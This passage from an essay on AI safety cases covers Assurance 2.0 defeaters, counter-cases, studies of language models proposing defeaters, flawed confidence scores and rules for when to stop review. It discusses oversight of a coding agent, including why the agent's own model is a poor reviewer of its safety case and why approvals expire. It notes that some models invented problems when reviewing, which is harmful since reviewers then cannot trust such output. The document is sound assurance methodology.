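These techniques raise many doubts, and reviewers need a way to make sure that somebody answers them. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework calls such doubts "defeaters" and makes them a permanent part of the safety case, just as hazards are part of a hazard log.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The argument divides "the light is OK" into claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a side-claim that nothing else needs considering. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim: the light works now, but it might soon fail. The three original claims are still true, but the side-claim, and therefore the top claim, is unsupported until the argument's author adds a branch about whether the light will keep working.

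An author can resolve a defeater by refuting it, by changing the system or the argument, or by accepting it as a residual risk and explaining in writing why it is small enough. While any defeater is unresolved, the safety case counts as "open". The framework lets authors keep refuted defeaters as comments, so later reviewers don't have to raise the same doubts again.

Recording doubts as defeaters in a safety case is a good way to keep them from getting lost, but it doesn't help reviewers find them. Bloomfield and colleagues say that their report does not cover how to search for defeaters. A safety case with only three defeaters may be very sound, or its reviewers may not have searched thoroughly.

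In a counter-case, a separate team argues for the opposite of the top claim, which gives its members a reason to search for what is missing. This follows Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the team start by treating each claim as a possible source of doubt and arguing that each problem the safety case's author claims to have solved remains. The team has an advantage because it needs only one strong objection.

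For the coding agent, the team might argue that shops could lose a week of payments. It would need to show that engineers are losing track of the code, that the supplier can withdraw the model at short notice, and that nobody else could repair the system quickly. The team could test each step, for example by timing a repair without the agent. A counter-case is the best of these techniques for finding combinations of risks because it follows one sequence of events from beginning to end.

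Using an independent team is also the most expensive option, and a team that works entirely independently may raise doubts that have little to do with the argument. One strong objection can also end the search. Once the team has shown that payments might stop, it has little reason to look for a second route to harm. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they had yet to evaluate how useful counter-cases are. In earlier work on cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues recommended that at least some of the people looking for defeaters come from outside the company.

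### Language models as reviewers

A language model can suggest hundreds of defeaters (doubts about a safety argument) in a few minutes. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported early results on two systems, in which models found both known defeaters and plausible ones that nobody had foreseen. Later studies measured how useful such suggestions are.

Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, describes a study of 171 defeaters (doubts about an argument) that a model wrote for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where and why. Only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's suggestions to their own safety cases. About 23% of the defeaters were found only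 by people and about 30% only by the model, so a review that used just one of them would have missed roughly a quarter.

At that rate, a reviewer reads about three suggestions for each useful one. If each takes five minutes, 171 suggestions take 14 hours and yield about 55 useful doubts, or one every quarter of an hour, which is a reasonable use of time. Viger also notes that an invented doubt is safer than an invented reassurance, because it only wastes time. But a reviewer who has read 100 useless suggestions may skim the next one, even if it matters.

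It is harder than it sounds to say which suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how far two human reviewers had agreed when they rated the defeaters in the first study. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of ratings on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share they would be expected to agree on by chance. For the cruise control, they agreed on 42 of 75 ratings of the reason given for the doubt, or 56%. Chance would have produced about 57%, so kappa was about −0.02. The highest value for any part of the rating was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hit rates like 52% therefore depend a lot on who does the rating.

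Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating, and report that it agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other. That comparison favors the program, because they tested it mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, where almost any third opinion would look like an improvement. In its ratings of what was wrong and why, the program also gave the top mark 169 times out of 184, while the two reviewers gave it 102 and 125 times. Used as a filter, it would let through 92% of suggestions, so it wouldn't save reviewers much reading.

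False alarms are also hard to count. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model was given 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the examples in Leveson and Thomas's handbook and judged whether each hazard could lead to the paired loss. It proposed many links that the handbook doesn't include. When the researchers looked more closely, they concluded that several were real and the experts had left them out. They decided this after seeing the model's answers, which may have influenced them, but a list written by experts is clearly an imperfect answer key.

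Yu and colleagues asked four models to review whole safety cases using rules based on established review criteria. The models could detect and describe some problems, but they also invented others, and many of their comments were too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

All four of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4, which wrote the 171 defeaters, is even older. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better, but a better model won't make human reviewers agree about which doubts matter. The agent's own model is also a poor choice for finding what its safety case leaves out, just as a copy of the agent is a poor reviewer of its code. In their robotics example, Barrett and colleagues likewise don't count a checking tool as an independent check if the agent helped to write it.

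### Confidence scores that hide a gap

A manager may want a single number for how much to trust the safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating one. For nine of them, they constructed an example in which the method gave an implausible answer. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to build on.

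One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the method scores the support for the top claim at 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence for one hazard was almost worthless. The score fell only to 0.77, and the method still judged the argument acceptable, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. When they counted 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08 and the argument failed. An author could therefore get a weak safety case past this method by splitting its best-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

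In another example, a published calculation gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, assuming 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, which means almost total distrust of the list, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule avoids that mistake because it multiplies the confidence in independent claims, so a completeness claim with 0.1% confidence would reduce the result to 0.1% or less. But somebody still has to supply the numbers, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them. Barrett and colleagues tried having language models simulate a panel of experts, partly so that others could reproduce the estimates. Reproducibility is not enough, though, because a method that always gave "medium" as its result would be perfectly repeatable, as Graydon and Holloway note.

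Bloomfield and colleagues use confidence numbers to see which parts of a safety case need more work, rather than to pass or fail it, and this seems sensible. A reviewer who receives a confidence score can also test the method in an hour. The reviewer sets confidence in the hazard list close to zero, then splits one hazard into ten. If the score barely changes after the first step, or changes a lot after the second, it is a poor guide to whether the system is safe.

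### When to stop

A reviewer can stop and reject the argument after finding one serious objection that nobody can answer. The team in the robotics example saved a lot of work by not developing a branch any further once it found such an objection. This also changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether it would pay for the missing controls and evidence.

Approval is harder, because no search can show that nothing is left to find. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a safety case when people have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. But a reviewer who has hardly looked will know of few doubts, so the test also needs a rule for when to stop searching. A reasonable rule is to stop when two different techniques in a row find nothing that would change the decision.

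Suppose reviewers find six serious hazards from the independent lists, three more from the second division and one more from past incidents. They can stop if the prompt lists and the comparison with another field then add none, but they should carry on if the comparison adds two. The rule should be stricter when the harm would be permanent. For an agent whose damage engineers can undo in four hours, one round that finds no new serious hazards may be enough. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, a company should also want a counter-case from an outside team.

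Reviewers will often run out of time or money before they stop finding serious hazards. They should then report how many they found with the last technique, so that whoever accepts the remaining risk knows whether the search was still producing results.

Any approval should also have an end date. In the robotics example, the claim expires after three months. If anyone changes the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent can only propose changes until the company revalidates it. The software company could adopt the same rules, and also reopen its review if its engineers need more than four hours to restore payments without the agent.
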